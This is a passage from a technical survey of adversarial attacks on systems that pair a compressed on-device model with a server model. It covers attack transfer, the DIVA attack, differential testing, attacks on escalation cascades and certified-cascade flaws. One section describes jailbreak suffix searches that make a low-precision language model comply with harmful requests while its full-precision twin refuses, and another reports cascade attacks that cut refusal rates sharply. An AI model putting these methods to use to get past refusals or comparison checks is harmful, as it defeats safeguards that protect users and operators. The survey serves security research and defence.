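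In one example with ResNet20, the model gave its first choice a probability of at least 80% on only 110 of 536 disagreements. If the same proportion held in the calculation above, raising an alarm only for confident disagreements would cut the 80 false alarms to about 16. Some false alarms would remain even under a very strict rule, since Hu and colleagues found 226 disagreements on the object photographs with a margin above 0.95, all involving 8-bit TensorFlow Lite copies. An attacker who knows the rule can also stop as soon as the device's answer changes, while the margin is still small, so the attack looks like an ordinary disagreement.

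Alternatively, the server can measure the gap between the two models' probabilities. Hao and colleagues found that the gap for the correct answer averaged 7.9 percentage points on clean images, 18.6 to 25 points under plain PGD, and 56.6 to 72.4 points under an attack designed to separate the two models. These averages are not enough to set a threshold. A threshold of 40 points looks promising against the last attack, but even if no gap is negative, nearly a fifth of clean images could exceed it and still average 7.9 points overall. The operator needs that share to be about one in 1,000 to get one false alarm per attack. In use, the server wouldn't know the correct answer, so it would have to compare the two models' probabilities for the device's answer or for its own.

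Thresholds can also fail when conditions change. Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, tested a detector for a related setup in which the device runs the first layers of a network and the server runs the rest. The detector checks the values sent between the two for tampering. Simulated interference on the connection raised its false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 30.1%, although similar noise hardly affected the classifier.

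### Whether attacks carry over

An attack "transfers" when an input built to fool one model also fools another. In most of the experiments below, an attack counts as a transfer even if the two models give different wrong answers, so their transfer rates are upper limits on the share of attacks that a live comparison would miss.

Early results suggested that few attacks would fool both models. In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre trained a full-precision network and separate networks at 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers. Most attacks made against a network at one precision transferred poorly to networks at other precisions.

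Bernhard and colleagues offered two explanations. First, rounding can erase an attack by moving the original and altered values to the same grid point. Second, the networks' gradients pointed in different directions. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was close to 0, so the pixel changes that most increased one network's loss had little effect on another's.

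Some of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking, where an attack fails because it can't get a useful gradient. The ZOO attack estimates the gradient by moving pixel values slightly up and down and measuring how the output changes. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the full-precision network's accuracy to 0%, but a 2-bit network, with rounded weights and activations (the values passed between layers), still got 83% right. Rounding usually erased the effect of the pixel change. When it didn't, the change pushed a value to the next grid point and made the output jump, so the gradient estimate was useless in both cases. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which replaces the rounding step with a smooth approximation when it computes gradients, cut the same 2-bit network's accuracy to 6%.

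Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, found another sign of masking. They looked for a single pattern of pixel changes that fools a network on many images. On CIFAR-10, patterns built directly on low-bit networks fooled them on 54–63% of images, while patterns built on the full-precision network fooled them on at least 67%. An attack normally works best on the model it was built for, so when an attack built on another model does better, the direct attack was a poor one, and its failure doesn't show that the device model is safe.

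Results were different for pruned models. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) built attacks on full networks and tested them on copies with 10–50% of the filters removed. PGD cut the full ResNet50's accuracy to 7.8%, and copies pruned with one common rule scored between 7.1% and 8.3% on the same images, so the attack transferred nearly completely. A few copies made with another rule did somewhat better, such as a lightly pruned MobileNet that kept 18.3% accuracy, compared with 7.4% for the original.

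Matachana and colleagues had already found that patterns built on networks pruned after training harmed the full network as much as patterns built on the full network itself. Patterns built on networks pruned during training were about half as harmful. On CIFAR-10, however, the basic version of pruning during training also cut clean accuracy from 94.0% to 79.5%.

### Compressed from the original or trained separately

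The best test of why these results clash is by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. They attacked a device model and tried the results on the server model, which is the direction that matters when the attacker has bought a phone. Their measure compares that attack with the strongest alternative:

$$\text{relative fooling rate} = \frac{\text{server accuracy lost to attacks built on the device model}}{\text{server accuracy lost to attacks built on the server model}}$$

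A rate of 1 means that the device model is as useful to the attacker as the server model itself. On CIFAR-10, with a full-precision ResNet50 as the server model, they obtained these rates for FGSM, which takes a single large gradient step, and for PGD with ten steps:

| Device model | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy of the server model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pruned copy of the server model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
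| Smaller ResNet18 distilled from the server model | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| New ResNet50, trained from scratch at full precision | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| SqueezeNet, a different design, trained from scratch | 0.11 | 0.45 |

Whether the on-device model is derived from the server's weights strongly affects how well attacks transfer. Rounding the server's weights to 8 bits did not reduce transfer, while training the same design from scratch reduced it by a third for PGD and by more than four fifths for FGSM. Hong and colleagues also found that quantized and pruned copies had the gradients most similar to the server's, while models trained from scratch had less similar ones. This fits the weak transfer that Bernhard and colleagues found, because they trained a separate network for each precision.

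This result doesn't show how much low precision contributes by itself, because the new ResNet50 ran at full precision and Bernhard and colleagues changed the training and the precision together. To separate the two effects, someone would have to compress one network to 2 bits, train another from scratch at 2 bits, and run the same attacks on both.

*David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) is a counterexample. Costa and Pinto compressed three small image networks *after* training, to 8- and 16-bit integers for microcontrollers, and attacks made on the originals still transferred poorly to the compressed copies. The 16-bit copies were easier to fool with these attacks than the 8-bit ones, because 8-bit rounding maps more nearby values to the same number and so is more likely to erase a small change. They also found that rounding tends to weaken small changes and can amplify large ones.

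Rounding the input can have the same effect. In *TREND* (2020), transfer was very low for networks that reduce the image to 1 or 2 bits before processing it. Hong and colleagues saw something similar with a Google cloud service that accepted only whole-number pixel values. PGD attacks built on an approximation of the downloaded device model achieved a relative fooling rate of only 0.10, and Hong and colleagues attribute much of this to the rounding. The low rate may be due more to fragile attacks than to the two models, since an attacker can search among whole-number images from the start.

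Hong and colleagues' first row seems the best guide for an ordinary phone with an 8-bit copy of the server's model, though the exact rate is uncertain. When Hao and colleagues ran PGD on their 8-bit ResNet50 alone, the original model was also wrong on roughly 58% of the photographs. They had trained the copy further after quantizing it, which might explain the incomplete transfer. But PGD still transferred almost perfectly when Hong and colleagues retrained a full-precision copy for 200 passes over the data. At either rate, comparing the two models' outputs would miss many attacks if the wrong answers match. Hong and colleagues found the extreme case in Amazon's SageMaker Edge service, where the device and server models were functionally identical and nearly every attack transferred.

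### Making each copy different

If similarity helps the attacker, the developer can try to remove it. Hong and colleagues retrained device models to be less similar to the server model, and attacks then transferred 50–80% less often. In two studies from 2026, every phone gets a different copy of the model, so that an attacker who extracts one phone's copy cannot easily fool the other phones.

*Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) splits each row of weights into a length and a direction and adds random noise only to the direction. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also rearranges the layers. With the second method at moderate strength, attacks built on one phone's copy succeeded 46% of the time on other phones and 42% of the time on the developer's original. Attacks built on the original succeeded 80% of the time on the phones.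 Keeping the server model secret therefore helps, but if the server runs the original, an attack built on a phone's copy would still fool both models about four times in ten.

The success rates in *Mind Your Boundaries* are more relevant to comparing two models' outputs, because the attacker had to produce one particular wrong answer. At a similar setting, 35% of attacks built on a phone's copy of a model made both the copy and the original give that answer.

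Altered copies also cause more false alarms. *Mind Your Boundaries* reports an average accuracy loss of 1.08 percentage points. A copy that loses that much must answer at least 1.08% of ordinary inputs differently from the original. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, that means at least 11 false alarms per attack. The true number is probably higher, because accuracy doesn't fall when newly wrong answers are offset by newly correct ones.

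### Several models as an alarm

Bernhard and colleagues used disagreement among five networks to detect adversarial examples, which transferred poorly between the networks. The ensemble answered only if at least four networks agreed on CIFAR-10, or all five on SVHN. They needed the looser rule on CIFAR-10 because separately trained networks often disagree. Even when the full-precision network classified a clean CIFAR-10 image correctly, the other four all agreed only 75% of the time.

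With these rules, the group answered 87% of clean images on both datasets. It was 90% accurate on the CIFAR-10 images it answered, barely above the 89% that the full-precision network scored on all the CIFAR-10 images. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, refusing 13% of clean images would mean refusing about 130 clean images for every attack.

The group of networks gave modest protection in return. When Bernhard and colleagues built Carlini-Wagner attacks on the full-precision network, the networks together filtered out or correctly classified 60% of them on CIFAR-10 and more than 80% on SVHN. Against SPSA, which needs only the model's outputs, the CIFAR-10 figure was 41%. The share of FGSM attacks that fooled all four other networks varied with the network attacked. It was 37% for the 2-bit network, 9% for the 1-bit networks, and 43% for one SVHN network.

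Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in 2017, needs only one model. The detector runs the model on the original image and on simplified versions, such as ones with fewer colour levels or some blurring. It flags the image if the output changes a lot, on the theory that simplifying an image removes a delicate attack but leaves the object recognizable. When a device model rounds its inputs and activations, a detector can similarly compare its output with that of the full-precision server model, which serves as the unsimplified run.

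Both detectors work best if the attacker does not know about them. Bernhard and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the network's design but not how the device implemented it, and they acknowledge that the defence is useless against an attacker who does. Anyone who extracts the model from a phone has that knowledge. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) gave the attacker full knowledge of feature squeezing and other combined defences, and the attacks succeeded with only small changes to the images.

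The same method works in principle against a device and a server. The attacker picks a wrong answer *c* and looks for an allowed change that makes both models give it:

$$\max_{x' \in x+\mathcal{S}} \;\; \log p_{\text{device}}(c \mid x') + \log p_{\text{server}}(c \mid x')$$

PGD can fool both models by adding their gradients at every step, which roughly doubles the computation. The attacker can also defeat a threshold on the difference in confidence by adding a penalty that keeps the two probabilities close. An attacker without the server model's parameters can use the device model, or a full-precision version restored from it, as a stand-in. When the device model is an 8-bit copy of the server model, Hong and colleagues' results suggest that even a plain attack on the device model often fools both.

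A server model with a different design and separate training would be harder to fool together with the device model, but the two would also disagree more often on ordinary inputs. None of these experiments ran the joint attack on such a pair, so they do not show how much harder it would be. The rates for SqueezeNet and the other unrelated models come from attacks made without using the second model, and an attacker who targets both should succeed more often.

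## Experiments on inputs built to fool only the device's model

An attacker can also craft an input that the device's model gets wrong but the server's model gets right. Comparing the two models' outputs live should expose such an input, but replaying it only on the server should not.

### How DIVA works

Hao and colleagues built an attack of this kind and called it DIVA, short for "differential evasive attack". For an image *x* with the right answer *y*, it looks among the allowed changes for the one that maximizes

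$$p_{\text{server}}(y \mid x') \;-\; c\; p_{\text{device}}(y \mid x')$$

The first term rewards the attacker for keeping the server model's confidence in the right answer high, and the second for lowering the device model's. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two and is normally 1. An image then scores 0 if both models give the right answer a probability of 1 or both give it a probability of 0, so the attacker gains only where the models differ. The search is PGD with this expression in place of the usual loss, and it uses gradients from both models.

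In one example, the server model classified a photograph of a pineapple correctly with 100.0% confidence and the device model did so with 98.5%, giving a score of 0.015. The attacked photograph looks the same to a person, but the device model classified it as a "cairn", a man-made pile of stones, with 79.2% confidence, while the server model still classified it as a pineapple with 76.1%. The device model's confidence in "pineapple" was therefore at most 20.8%, which raised the score to at least 0.55. An alarm limited to disagreements at 80% confidence or higher would have missed this one, because both models were just below that level.

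### Success rates with and without the server model

Hao and colleagues tested DIVA on ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121, three standard networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They made an 8-bit copy of each network and chose 3,000 photographs that all the models classified correctly. Each attack had 20 steps and could change a pixel value by at most 8 of 255 levels. They counted an attack as successful only if the device model misclassified the photograph while the server model still classified it correctly.

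| Attack | What the attacker can read | Only the device model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the device model | device model | 30.2–50.9% |
| DIVA | both models | 92.3–97% |
| DIVA with a stand-in for the server model | device model | 71.1–96.2% |
| DIVA with stand-ins for both models | neither model | 30.3–77.2% |

Keeping the server model right only slightly reduced how often the attacker fooled the device model. With access to both models, DIVA fooled the device model on 95.1% to 97.0% of the images, compared with 98.4% to 98.7% for PGD.

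The third row of the table matters most for phones, where the attacker usually has only the device model. Hao and colleagues extracted the weights, scales and zero-points from the 8-bit model, then trained a full-precision network of the same design on 12,811 images to imitate it. They then ran DIVA on the device model and this stand-in. The result is impressive, but the attacker had an advantage because the server model and, where possible, the stand-in both started from public ImageNet weights. A company that trains its server model privately might be harder to attack this way, although the attacker could still start the stand-in from the device model's weights.

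When the attacker had neither model's parameters, DIVA was much less reliable, and many of its successes were small disagreements. Under a stricter definition of success, where the device's wrong answer had to be outside the server's five most likely answers, DIVA succeeded 17.6% to 21% of the time, less often than PGD.

Building a stand-in for the device model from its answers alone seems practical. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) attacked 8-bit image classifiers of the kind that run on microcontrollers. They sent in 50,000 images, recorded only the output labels, and trained a stand-in that gave the same label on 82–84% of inputs. At the camera sensor's top speed of 30 frames per second, that many queries would take about 28 minutes if the chip kept up. PGD and FGSM attacks on the stand-in cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.3% to as little as 38.0%. They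 did not try to keep a server model's answers correct, which this version of DIVA also requires.

### Pruned copies and faces

DIVA also works on pruned models. Hao and colleagues pruned the three networks to a third of their size, and DIVA fooled only the device model on at least 97.8% of images, whether or not they also quantized the pruned copy. PGD's success rate was much closer to DIVA's than it had been on quantized copies, because the pruned copies were less like their originals. Even on clean photographs, only one of the two models was right in 17.1% to 33.5% of cases. Live comparison would therefore expose more of the ordinary attacks on a pruned copy, but if one input in 1,000 were an attack, it would also raise at least 170 to 335 false alarms per attack. Hong and colleagues found that PGD attacks on a pruned CIFAR-10 model transferred fully to the server model, so whether PGD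 fools only the device model probably depends on how heavily the developer prunes.

In a more realistic test, Hao and colleagues trained a face-recognition model on photographs of 150 well-known people and ran its 8-bit copy on an ARM processor, the type found in phones. The original was 99.4% accurate and the copy 99.0%, yet DIVA succeeded on 98% of the test images. In one, the device model identified Nicolas Cage as Jerry Seinfeld with 95.7% confidence, while the server model still recognized Cage with 93.4% confidence.

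Choosing the victim's new identity was much harder. On average, the attack could make the device mistake each of the ten people tested for 8.3 of the 150 people in the dataset. That is enough to avoid a watch list, where any wrong name will do, but an attacker trying to unlock a particular person's phone would usually fail. Hao and colleagues added the noise directly to image files, whereas an attacker who holds a printed photograph up to a camera would have to preserve very small pixel changes through the printer, the lighting and the lens.

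### Robust training

Adversarial training, the usual defence, makes DIVA less successful by the count used above. Hao and colleagues quantized a published ResNet50 that its developers had trained on attacked images, then repeated the attacks on the original and quantized models. PGD fooled only the device model on 10.5% of images, and DIVA with *c* = 5 did so on 12.8%. With *c* = 1.5, the best value they found, DIVA's rate was 10.1% higher than PGD's, or about 21% if they meant percentage points.

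But the device model was still wrong most of the time, with an accuracy of 22.6% under PGD and 21.8% under DIVA. The ordinary ResNet50 copy had kept only 1–3%, so the training helped, but the server model also made most of the remaining errors. Hao and colleagues suggest that the training brings the two models' decision boundaries closer together. They do not report how much accuracy the robust model lost on clean images. They note that this training takes much more computation than ordinary training, which is why developers typically apply it only to the full-precision model.

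### What each check would catch

The table gives results per 1,000 attacked images, calculated from the rates Hao and colleagues published for ResNet50. They did not run the checks themselves. The last two rows assume that the accuracy and success rates for the robust model refer to the same set of images.

| Attack | Device model wrong | Server model wrong too | Server model right |
|---|---|---|---|
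| PGD | 987 | 579 | 408 |
| DIVA | 970 | about 1 | about 969 |
| PGD, robust model | 774 | 669 | 105 |
| DIVA (*c* = 5), robust model | 782 | 654 | 128 |

Server-only replay can reveal an attack only if the server model is also wrong and the operator knows the right answer, so it would miss nearly all of the 970 successful DIVA inputs. Live comparison would expose nearly all of them, because it always flags an image on which only the device model is wrong. For the other two networks, it would expose at least 95% of successful inputs, even under the least favourable combination of published rates.

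For PGD the order is reversed. Replay would reveal 579 of the 987 successful attacks, while live comparison is certain to flag only 408, or about two fifths. Live comparison would also flag any of the other 579 on which the two models gave different wrong answers, but Hao and colleagues do not report how many there were. Robust training lowers the share of successful PGD attacks that live comparison is certain to flag to about one in seven.

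The attacker therefore has to know which check the operator uses. DIVA is the right choice against replay and a poor one against live comparison, where plain PGD or the joint attack on both models works better. An operator can exploit this. Every device error is either shared with the server model, in which case replay reveals it, or not shared, in which case comparison does. If the operator has the right answers and secretly chooses one of the two checks at random for each input, they should catch at least half of the device's errors whatever the attacker does. (An operator with both the right answer and the device's answer does not need the server model at all, but right answers usually require human labour.)

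DIVA inputs also stand out by their confidence gap. The average gaps of 56.6 to 72.4 points mentioned earlier come from DIVA. But live comparison would still raise about 80 false alarms for each attack, and an execution check would accept every DIVA input.

### Searching for disagreements before release

An ordinary audit misses DIVA inputs because they are not in the test set. Testers can use differential testing to look for such inputs before an attacker finds them. They give two versions of a program the same input, compare the outputs, and change the input to increase the difference. Hao and colleagues took the idea for DIVA from this method.

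*DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) searches near the decision boundary, where a model's top two choices are almost tied. A compressed model's boundary is close to the original's but not identical, so an input near one of them has a good chance of falling between the two, where the models disagree. The margin condition cannot guarantee agreement on these small-margin inputs. The tool makes 1,000 noisy copies of an image and favours those with the smallest gap between the top two scores. It mixes their pixels, adds random changes, and repeats this until the models disagree. It needs the models' scores but not their gradients.

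Xie and colleagues gave the tool 100 images and three minutes for each. It found a disagreement for 98% to 100% of the images with 8-bit TensorFlow Lite copies of three small networks, and for 90% to 100% with 8-bit Core ML copies. It also found disagreements when they converted the networks without quantizing them, for 4% to 18% of images with TensorFlow Lite and 85% to 100% with Core ML. They suspect that differences in floating-point precision or in the software caused these disagreements. The phone and the server can therefore disagree even when they run the same weights.

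*Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces DFLARE, a faster tool that adds noise or blur to a single image or changes random pixels. It keeps the new version if the two models' top probabilities are at least as far apart as before, and it breaks near-ties in favour of images that produce a new pair of outputs. On 21 pairs of models, DFLARE found a disagreement from every starting image, using 25 queries and half a second on average. DiffChaser needed about 3,600 queries, and on the three ImageNet networks it succeeded for 12% to 21% of the images.

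DFLARE's 100% is easier to reach than DIVA's 97% because DFLARE stops at any disagreement between the two models, even one where the server model is wrong and the device model is right. Its changes to the input also don't have to be invisible. This hardly matters to a developer, because any disagreement is useful information about the device model.

Standard adversarial attacks are a poor way to find inputs that fool only the device's model. When Tian and colleagues attacked digit classifiers with FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner method, an average of only 18.6 in 10,000 attacked images made the original and compressed models disagree. The rest may have fooled both models or neither.

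The number of queries DFLARE needs to find a disagreement also helps a developer choose between copies. Tian and colleagues made 13 copies of one network by pruning a different layer each time. All 13 were between 86.24% and 86.37% accurate, so a test set could hardly distinguish them. DFLARE needed far more queries for the copy with its last layer pruned than for the one with its first layer pruned, which suggests that pruning the last layer produced the more faithful copy. *DiverGet* similarly looks for natural-seeming distortions of remote-sensing images on which models of different precision disagree, and *DiffGAN* (2024) generates images that help developers choose between two models.

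### Repairing the device model

After a tool finds thousands of disagreements, the developer will want to remove them. To do this, Tian and colleagues added a small network after the device model. It receives the device model's probabilities and predicts the answer the server model would have given. They trained it on 400 inputs that caused disagreements and 400 that did not.

On new inputs, the extra network corrected an average of 32.7% of the disagreements and created new ones on 4.2% of the inputs where the models had agreed. The best net improvement was 48.48%, for a pruned digit classifier. On the three ImageNet networks, the extra network corrected 19% to 29% of the disagreements and created new ones on 4% to 7% of the other inputs. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, and attacks were as easy to correct as DFLARE's inputs, the network would create more than 200 new disagreements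 for every attack it corrected.

Tian and colleagues ran DFLARE again on six repaired models. It still found a disagreement from every starting image, but it used 1.5 to 4.5 times as many queries.

Training the model with compression in mind may work better than correcting it afterwards. *Towards Understanding Model Quantization for Reliable Deep Neural Network Deployment*, another version of Hu and colleagues' study, found that quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding while the model learns, can produce fewer disagreements than three other kinds of training. But Hao and colleagues stopped this training after two passes over the data because further passes did not improve accuracy and made the copy disagree with the original more often. They had used it on every quantized copy that DIVA fooled, so it is not a defence against a deliberate attack.

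Few defences are designed for this attack. TriQDef, a recent defence for quantized networks by Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, targets the opposite problem of conspicuous patches that fool copies of a network at many precisions.

### The same attack on language models

Hao and colleagues published their code, but independent replications of the image results seem rare or absent. The closest follow-up work, from 2026, is on language models, where the attacker wants a "jailbreak", an answer to a request the model should refuse.

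Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, run one model at two levels of precision and search for a suffix *s* to add to a harmful request *r*:

$$\min_{s}\; L_{\text{low}}(\text{compliance} \mid r + s) \;+\; \lambda\, L_{\text{high}}(\text{refusal} \mid r + s)$$

Each loss *L* is high when the model is unlikely to produce the given opening, so a good suffix makes the low-precision version likely to comply and the high-precision version likely to refuse. The constant *λ*, set to 1, balances the two aims. The search uses gradients to pick promising tokens, tries many single-token replacements, and keeps the best.

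Wang and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests on four models of 7 billion parameters. They succeeded in 99.5% of cases when the two versions of a model used 16-bit and 8-bit integers, and in 84.0% even when the two versions used slightly different 16-bit floating-point formats. A standard attack on only one version split the two versions of Llama 2 on 8% of requests, compared with 68% for the joint search in the same number of steps.

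These rates probably overstate the danger, because Wang and colleagues decided whether a jailbreak had worked from the wording of the first sentence. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, compared two ways of judging the answers. They looked for one suffix that would work on any request, using Qwen3-4B at 16 bits and a 4-bit copy of it, a pair much closer to a real server and phone. On 426 new requests, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 80% of the 4-bit model's answers as harmful, 35 percentage points more than for the 16-bit model. A language model that judged whether the answer actually fulfilled the request found much less:

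| Harmful answers, judged by a language model | Without the suffix | With the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model | 35.9% | 32.6% |
| 4-bit copy | 44.1% | 46.2% |
| Difference | 8.2 points | 13.6 points |

Many of the 4-bit model's answers began with "Sure" but contained little of use to the attacker. More than half of the increase in the difference came from the 16-bit model, which refused more often with the suffix than without it. An operator who replayed these requests on the server would therefore see slightly more refusals than usual. The two studies' rates are not directly comparable. Agnihotri and colleagues tested only one model family in this attack, and they sought a single suffix for all requests, which is harder than finding a separate one for each, as Wang and colleagues did.

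For text, a live comparison would work better if it checked whether both models refused, rather than whether their words matched. It would still raise false alarms, since the two Qwen models must have treated at least 8.2% of the harmful requests differently even without the suffix. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between the two versions grew most sharply in the first layer, the early attention layers and the output layers. To reduce such differences, they suggest keeping only those parts at higher precision, but they have not tested whether this stops the attack.

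## Experiments on systems that send only doubtful cases to the server

Live comparison detects most inputs that fool only the device's model, but it requires sending every input to the server. Escalation sends only the inputs on which the device model's answer gets a low confidence score, and the server's answer then replaces the device's. The score may be the top probability, the margin, or the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Some language systems instead use a small decision model that predicts from the question and the answer whether the answer is good enough.

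Sending only doubtful cases to the server works well on ordinary inputs. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied EdgeBoost, which sorts small photographs into 100 classes. Its device model is 74.3% accurate and its server model is 90.8% accurate. EdgeBoost sends the server only the 46% of photographs with a margin below 0.72, and the two models together are 89.8% accurate.

### Why a confident mistake stays on the device

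If the device escalates a share *q* of the inputs, the accuracy of the whole system is

$$A = (1-q)\,A_{\text{device, kept}} + q\,A_{\text{server, sent}}$$

The server model's accuracy matters only for the inputs it receives. Suppose an attacker prepares 1,000 images that the device model gets wrong, 900 of them with a confidence score above the threshold. The server receives only the other 100. A server model that is 90% accurate on those 100 leaves 910 of the 1,000 images wrong, and a perfect one still leaves 900 wrong.

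Some of Hao and colleagues' images would have had this effect, although their attack did not aim for high confidence. When the device model misidentified Nicolas Cage as Jerry Seinfeld, its margin was at least 0.914, so EdgeBoost's rule would have kept the answer. The model's confidence on the pineapple image was just under 80%, so a rule with an 80% threshold would have sent the image to the server, which would have corrected the answer.

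### Suppressing escalation in language models

In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) tested 33 cascades, which are chains of two or three language models with a decision model after each one except the last. They used 12 kinds of language model and 200 test queries from each of nine datasets. They added a short string of odd words to each query, then measured the accuracy of the final answer, the running time, and the number of tokens the models read and wrote, weighted by each model's size.

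The attack targets the first model and its decision model, both of which might run on a phone. An attacker can tune it to make the decision model accept wrong answers, which lowers accuracy, or to make it pass queries on, which raises cost. These are the largest effects:

| Largest effect | Cascade and task | No attack | Random words added | Attack | Strongest model alone, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
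| Accuracy down 84.6% | three models, questions about a passage | 81.0% | 69.0% | 12.5% | 86.5% |
| Token cost up 148.9% | two models, questions about a passage | 102 | 215 | 255 | 277 |
| Time up 108.9% | two models, sentences from given words | 2.02 s | 2.63 s | 4.22 s | 4.41 s |

The percentages are relative changes, so the fall of 84.6% is a drop of 68.5 percentage points. No single setting produced all three maxima. When Sun and colleagues tuned the attack to reduce the accuracy of the two-model cascade in the second row, the cascade's token cost fell from 102 to 61 because fewer queries reached the larger model, so an operator monitoring only cost would have seen an improvement.

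The increases in cost are less alarming than they look. Random words alone more than doubled the token cost in the second row. The full attack wiped out most of the savings from using a cascade, but the operator would still have paid slightly less than for sending every query to the strongest model.

More typical figures come from five tasks on a two-model cascade that starts with GPT-2, a 2019 model that is very weak by current standards. Accuracy fell by 70–75% under one setting, and token cost rose by 26–67% under the other. The same strings were less effective on cascades of commercial models that the attacker could not inspect, where accuracy fell by 17–25%. With GPT-3.5 backed by a version of GPT-4o, for example, it fell from 93.5% to 76.0%.

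The clearest evidence that escalation itself failed comes from a test on news headlines about gold prices. The attack cut the cascade's accuracy from 78% to 21%, but the stronger model alone still got 63% of the attacked queries right. So on at least 42% of the queries, the cascade gave a wrong answer when the stronger model would have given a right one. The decision model's rate of correct choices fell from 86.5% to 18%. On a set of harmful requests, another cascade's refusal rate fell from 97% to 18%.

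Sun and colleagues argue that this weakness is built into cascades. For two models, their proof comes down to

$$P(\text{system wrong}) - P(\text{server wrong}) = P(\text{kept})\,\big[P(\text{device wrong} \mid \text{kept}) - P(\text{server wrong} \mid \text{kept})\big]$$

If the device model makes more mistakes on the inputs it keeps than the server model would, the system is less accurate than the server model alone. The paper calls this condition mild, but it did not hold in the paper's main test, where without an attack the cascade was right 78% of the time and the server model alone 76%. A good decision model can keep the inputs on which the device model is more accurate. An attacker can reverse this advantage by choosing inputs that the device model gets wrong and the decision model accepts.

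Filters that look for strange text gave limited protection. The strictest one, which measures characters per token, stopped 79% of the attacks on accuracy but also acted on 45.5% of harmless queries. The attacker in these tests did not try to make the added words look normal.

### Forcing escalation

The opposite attack lowers the device model's confidence, so that the server has to handle inputs the device could have answered. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Deferral*, tested it on pairs of models that answer questions about images, such as a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model backed by one with 32 billion. When they put the same 16-pixel border around every image, nearly all queries went to the larger model, even if the operator had set the threshold to escalate only a small share. The attack can also make the answers better. With two Gemma models and a planned share of 10%, accuracy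 on one benchmark rose from 74% to 90%.

The attack gives the user better answers, and the operator pays for the extra computation. Suppose the small model needs a fifth of the large one's computation. If 10% of queries escalate, the average query uses 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 of the computation of a large-model run. If every query escalates, it uses 1.2, which is four times as much and more than running the large model alone. JPEG compression, added noise and a reduced range of colours did not restore the normal escalation rate. The border covers about 14% of the picture and is easy to see, so the attack is better suited to a customer who wants the large model's answers at the small model's price than to someone trying to avoid notice.

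When Gu and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 levels, the share of images that EdgeBoost escalated to the server rose from 46.3% to 99.9%. An attacker who built the changes on a different model reached 69.4%. One who could see only whether the device had escalated an image reached 88.5%, with at most 31 tries per image. An attacker might learn this from response times, since the device model took 1.3 milliseconds and the server model took 27.4.

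At that speed the server can handle about 36.5 images per second. If users submit 50 per second, the server normally receives 23 of them. If an attacker submits 25 of those 50, the server receives all 25 plus 11.5 from honest users, which roughly equals its capacity. In Gu and colleagues' main simulation, the 99th-percentile delay for honest escalated requests became 10.46 times as long. With other arrival patterns, the factor ranged from 2.26 to 12.8.

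They timed the models on real hardware, using a Jetson Orin Nano board as the device and an A100 graphics processor as the server. They simulated the queue and left out the network. The setups in the other experiments were less like a phone working with a server. Sun and colleagues ran every open model on one machine with eight graphics cards, and Liu and colleagues assumed a provider that runs both models itself.

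To limit the damage, Gu and colleagues limit how many inputs each user can escalate and reserve server capacity for users who have logged in. They can also cap the total number of escalations from everyone else. A user whose request exceeds a limit gets the device's answer. With the total cap, the estimated accuracy for honest users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%, because some doubtful inputs no longer reached the server. The device model was right on only 28.8% of the attacked images, compared with 82.4% for a server model on nearly the same set. An attacker could therefore use up the cap with one batch of images and then send the ones they want the device to get wrong.

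### Certified models that lose their guarantee in a cascade

An operator could use a proof instead of a confidence score to decide which inputs to send to the server. The system would use the device model's answer if a certificate shows that no allowed change to the input could alter that answer, and would otherwise use the server's answer. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a system can give false guarantees even if every individual certificate is correct.

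For example, suppose the input is a single number that an attacker can change by up to 1. The device model outputs "dog" for inputs below 2 and "cat" for inputs of 2 or more. The server model outputs "cat" for all inputs above −3.

At 1.2, the device model answers "dog" but gets no certificate, because the attacker could move the input to 2.2. The server model answers "cat" with a certificate, so the system returns both. At 0.8, the attacker can reach at most 1.8, so the device model gets a certificate for "dog" and the system returns "dog". A change of 0.4 has therefore altered an answer that was certified against any change up to 1. The server's certificate was correct, since the server model would still answer "cat" at 0.8, but the system doesn't run the server model on that input.

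Mangal and colleagues exploited this in another group's published cascades of two to seven image classifiers. One digit cascade gave correct answers marked as certified on 96.3% of test images, but under attack it was right on only 11.2%. The best single model in that cascade gave correct answers with valid certificates on 95.5%, so adding the other models made the system far less safe. The attack disproved between 41% and 89% of the certificates in the digit cascades, but only 3% to 18% in cascades trained on CIFAR-10 photographs.

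They also give a sound alternative based on voting. The system issues a certificate only if the certified votes for the winning answer outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any rival. This can help with several models, but it gains little with one device model and one server model. If their votes count equally, both must certify the same answer, and if one vote counts for more, that model's certificate decides alone. The operator therefore has to either run the server model on every input or rely on the device model alone.

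### Defences against an attacker who knows them

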